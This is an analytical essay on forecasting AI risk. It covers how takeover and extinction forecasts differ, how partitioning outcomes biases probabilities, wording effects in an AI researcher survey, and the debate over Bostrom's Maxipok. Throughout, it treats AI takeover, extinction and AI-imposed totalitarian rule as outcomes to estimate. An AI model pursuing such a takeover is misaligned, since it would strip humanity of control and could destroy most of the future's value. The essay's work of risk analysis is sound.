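Sienicki and Sienicki add that estimates can't be combined directly if they use different horizons, endpoints or starting conditions. Public statements about AI risk often differ in all three. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

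These forecasts are about different events. A takeover in 2028 that left most people alive would count towards Christiano's forecast but not Hubinger's. An AI-designed pandemic that killed everyone in 2033 would count only towards Hubinger's. Adding the two probabilities would count some futures twice, and averaging them would not give the probability of any particular event. One person could consistently believe both forecasts.

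Converting one forecast into the other takes extra assumptions. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over a decade would be about 3% over three years, but the rate is unlikely to be constant while AI systems are improving quickly. To convert a risk of extinction into a risk of takeover, an analyst might use Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. A 10% risk of extinction would then imply a 40% risk of takeover. That calculation assumes that Hubinger would accept Greenblatt's guess, that AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, and that any extinction would happen within the decade. It would be much better to ask each forecaster for the chance of a takeover by a given date, and for the chance of extinction by that date with and without a takeover.

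### How splitting an outcome raises its probability

A list of outcomes can be a proper partition and still distort the estimate. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the future gives equal probability to open human government, permanent human dictatorship and AI rule, so AI rule gets 1/3. The list is then changed to divide AI rule into four outcomes: good treatment of humans, bad treatment, treatment that keeps changing, and extinction. With equal probability for each of the six outcomes, AI rule gets 2/3, although the forecaster has learned nothing.

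The way a list divides up possible outcomes can affect how likely people think each one is. *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In one of their experiments, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Describing a possibility in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call "unpacking" it, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. A list with four kinds of AI rule and a single row for human government could therefore make AI rule seem more likely and human government less likely.

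In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe a related bias, partition dependence. They think a typical forecaster starts by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know. Across five studies, the bias appeared for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Forecasts of lock-in may be especially prone to this bias, since nobody knows much about what happens over a million years.

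#### A large replication

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four earlier experiments with 603 people in the United States. The wording of each question suggested either two possibilities or many. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests a starting probability of 1/2 and the second 1/7.

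| Event | Equal odds under the "many" wording | Median answer, "two" wording | Median answer, "many" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular day is the week's hottest | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| The hottest day falls within a group of five days | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| A particular stock rises most | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The second row shows that the "many" wording can also raise people's answers, as it did when equal odds among seven days favoured the event. The job question matters most for AI forecasting because participants had some relevant evidence, an excerpt from a letter of recommendation. The wording still moved the median by 20 percentage points.

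Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and the difference for the stock question was not statistically significant. Ding and Feldman also offered people a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular stock rose the most that day. In the original study, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, which does not support an effect on choices. There is therefore stronger evidence that wording changes the probabilities people state than that it changes what they do.

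Most people also did not divide the probability evenly. With the "many" wording of the job question, 30% of participants answered within five percentage points of one in ten, compared with 16% under the other wording. Splitting AI rule into four would probably raise its estimated probability, but by less than the increase from 1/3 to 2/3 that an even division would produce.

### Different wordings in a survey of AI researchers

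Surveys of AI risk can have a similar problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which different groups answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% in the group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and 10% in the group asked how likely humans' inability to control future advanced AI was to cause it.

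Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Naming the cause may have made it easier to imagine, as *Support Theory* would predict. But because people tend to give round numbers, a small change in the answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16% and 19%. A third group answered the first question for only the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%, even though the original question included the risk in all later centuries.

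All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse, so an analyst can't use the result to fill in separate rows for extinction and for AI rule over surviving humans.

### Reducing the effect of the list

The simplest precaution is to divide the alternatives as finely as the outcome of interest. If AI rule has four rows, human government might need four too, such as a world of independent states, a democratic world government, a loose federation and rule by a small elite. This balances the list but doesn't make it neutral, because there is no particular reason to use eight rows.

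Another approach is to ask about broad outcomes first and divide them afterwards. The forecaster estimates the chance of an AI takeover, then the chance of extinction given a takeover, and multiplies the two. Adding more kinds of AI rule at the second step can't change the estimated chance of a takeover. But the first question has only two answers, so it may pull the estimate towards 50%. This makes the bias worse for an event that the forecaster would otherwise consider unlikely.

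No single list solves the problem, so an analyst can use two and compare the results. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, try to reduce partition dependence with a model in which a stated probability combines the evidence for an event with a prior belief in equal odds. A simple version is

stated probability = w × (share of rows) + (1 − w) × (underlying belief)

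where w is the weight on equal odds. Suppose forecasters give AI rule 17% when it is one of three rows and 27% when it takes up four of six. Its share of the rows has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, and the stated probability has risen by 10 points, so w is 0.3. The underlying belief is then (0.17 − 0.3 × 1/3) / 0.7, or 10%. Both of the forecasters' answers were well above what they would have said without the pull towards equal odds.

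The calculation works only if w is the same for both lists. It's also better to give the lists to different groups, since someone who sees both may adjust the second set of answers to match the first. Even if the exact correction is doubtful, a large gap between the two answers shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst drew up the list.

Asking for frequencies may also help, because *Support Theory* reports that unpacking changes frequency estimates less than probability estimates. Instead of asking for the probability of AI rule, the analyst could ask how many out of 1,000 civilisations like ours would end up under it. This fits the informed observer who has watched millions of such civilisations.

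The list should also include a row for futures it doesn't otherwise cover. Without that row, a forecaster has to count every unfamiliar future as one of the familiar ones. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes a similar practice in search and rescue, where planners assign probabilities to the places a person lost in the wilderness might be, including anywhere outside the search area.

### When unlike lock-ins can share a label

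Once the probabilities are sound, the analyst must decide whether a combined figure for "catastrophe" is useful. The next table adds a loss for each of the five bad outcomes, as a share of the value humanity could otherwise have expected. If conditions change over time, the loss should reflect their average over the whole horizon.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
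| AI takeover, then extinction | 3% | 100% | 3.0 points |
| AI-caused extinction without a takeover | 1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| AI takeover, then totalitarian rule | 1% | 110% | 1.1 |
| AI takeover, then looser rule | 2% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Totalitarian rule by humans | 2% | 60% | 1.2 |
| All five | 9% | 86% on average | 7.7 |

A loss of 110% means the outcome is worse than an empty world. Under a definition like Greaves's, all five outcomes count as catastrophes if the threshold is a 50% loss, but only the first three do if it is 90%. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 9% with the 50% threshold and 5% with the 90% threshold, while the expected loss is 7.7 points with either.

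The combined figure can also rank policies badly. Eliminating the 1% chance of extinction without a takeover would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and the expected loss by 1.0. Preventing half of the human dictatorships would also reduce the risk by one point, but the expected loss by only 0.6. Persuading a ruling system to spare humanity in a third of the futures where it would otherwise kill everyone would leave the risk at 9% but reduce the expected loss by 0.3.

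Pooling is harmless if the outcomes are about equally bad, or if each policy under consideration would change all their probabilities by the same proportion. For example, if two ways of delaying advanced AI would each scale down all five risks equally, the one that reduced the total more would also reduce the expected loss more. In other cases, the analyst can still publish the total but should use the separate rows to make decisions.

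### Maxipok and the two parts of an action's value

Bostrom's Maxipok principle makes the pooled figure the main guide to action. It recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the principle in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the Forethought paper that separates an action's value into two parts:

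(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

As before, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Each action is compared with a baseline, b, in which the time or money it would use goes to waste. MacAskill and Assadi call the value an action adds by changing P its existential impact, and the value it adds by changing K its trajectory impact. Maxipok works well if the actions with the best overall results also have nearly the best existential impact.

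Their main counterexample, Strong World Government, is the earlier case of a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism at a permanent cost of 5% of civilisation's value. If a future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
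- Overall impact: −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government, even though it reduces the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

The result depends on the risk being limited to this century. If bioterrorism would otherwise carry a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, humanity's chance of surviving all six would be about 94%. The world government would then be slightly better, at 0.95 against 0.94. A defender of Maxipok could reasonably say that dangers that justify a world government are unlikely to disappear after a hundred years. That changes which option is better, but the analyst still has to compare both parts of the value to find out.

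As it stands, the formula has no term for differences between catastrophes. To add one, let D be the expected value of the future if a catastrophe does happen. The difference an action makes is then

(Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − D_b) + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)(Dₓ − D_b)

The last term measures the benefit of the earlier policy, which left the chance of a takeover at 10% but raised the chance of good treatment from 40% to 60%. If the treatment is permanent, and good treatment is worth +20 and bad treatment −10, the policy raises D from 2 to 8, so the last term is 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 points. If human government is worth 50, reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would be worth less than this policy, at 0.01 × (50 − 2), or 0.48 points.

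### Whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Maxipok would be a safe guide if the trajectory impact of every realistic action were small. That would be the case under an assumption Forethought calls Dichotomy, which is that whatever people do, possible futures fall into one cluster near zero value and another of very high value, with little in between. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can also move probability from one cluster to the other, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject them all.

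#### Convergence on the best future

One argument is that any civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach, say, 90%, because its people would work out what is right and do it. An economic version of the argument is that people's desire for personal comforts is soon satisfied, while their desire to do good keeps growing with their resources. A civilisation with the wealth of whole galaxies would therefore spend almost all of it on doing good, even if its members were only slightly altruistic.

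Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he won't change his mind. Some selfish desires can also never be fully satisfied. A person could collect star systems as a hobby, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Even people with sincere moral aims might spend everything on temples to their god. These replies seem to me to show that convergence isn't inevitable, but they don't show that it's unlikely.

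#### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good the world can be. Value would rise with total wellbeing but level off, so most futures in which humanity survived would be close to the maximum. Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which fits this view.

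The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. A more serious problem is that badness appears to have no similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Forethought estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one system is already near the maximum, a future that filled all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so the theory would favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

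#### A huge gap between the best and the rest

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If other likely uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, a future without valorium is worth almost nothing by comparison.

The risk depends on how people or AI systems are likely to use resources, and the evidence on that is thin. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't settle the question, since most arrangements aren't cars either and General Motors still makes cars. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests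 that extreme experiences may be less exceptional than they seem. Forethought is agnostic about this argument.

#### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide up space, and only some of them might produce it. If the groups that did controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

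This argument is weaker if there are very many groups. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of using its resources well. With two equal groups, the future is as likely to be half good as to be at one of the extremes. With 10,000, it will almost certainly be within two percentage points of half good. All the futures in which humanity survives then have nearly the same value, as Dichotomy requires. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters, so it fails if anyone can shift the groups' values in the same direction. For example, raising each group's chance from 50% to 51% would improve every surviving future by a fiftieth, about as much as raising a 98% chance of survival by two points.

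MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who thinks Dichotomy is only 50% likely should give considerable probability to futures of middling value. A defender of Dichotomy could answer that more is at stake if it is true, so it should count for more in decisions. Forethought objects that the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories. A theory on which the best futures are 100,000 times better than the rest would outweigh one on which they are 1,000 times better, and a theory with a ratio of ten billion would outweigh both.

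#### If only extinction lasts

Another possible defence of Maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if even dictatorships fade in time, this supports preventing the extinction of civilisation rather than existential catastrophe in general. An AI takeover wouldn't count as the end of civilisation if the system built one of its own, so preventing the running case would no longer be a priority. MacAskill and Assadi also reject the premise, because they think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

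### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Strong World Government shows that Maxipok can fail, but it doesn't show how often, or that another simple rule would do better. Maxipok is also easier to agree on. Rival governments might cooperate to avoid destroying the world even if they disagree completely about which values should shape it.

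Defenders of Maxipok don't need the strict version of Dichotomy. They can make the weaker claim that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures destroy more than 90% of the value. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. On this view, a world government that destroys only 5% of the value is possible but unusual, and so is a universe divided evenly between good and bad civilisations.

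MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on a broader class of "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the allocation of resources in space. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that this doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

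An analyst can test the weaker claim on a particular list by comparing the expected loss from catastrophes with the expected loss from milder lock-ins. The five catastrophes in the earlier table have an expected loss of 7.7 points. A 40% chance of a milder lock-in that removes 10% of the future's value would add 4 points, about a third of the combined loss, which an analyst following Maxipok would overlook. A 5% chance would add only half a point, about 6% of the combined loss, so the analyst would overlook little unless milder lock-ins were much easier to prevent than the catastrophes.
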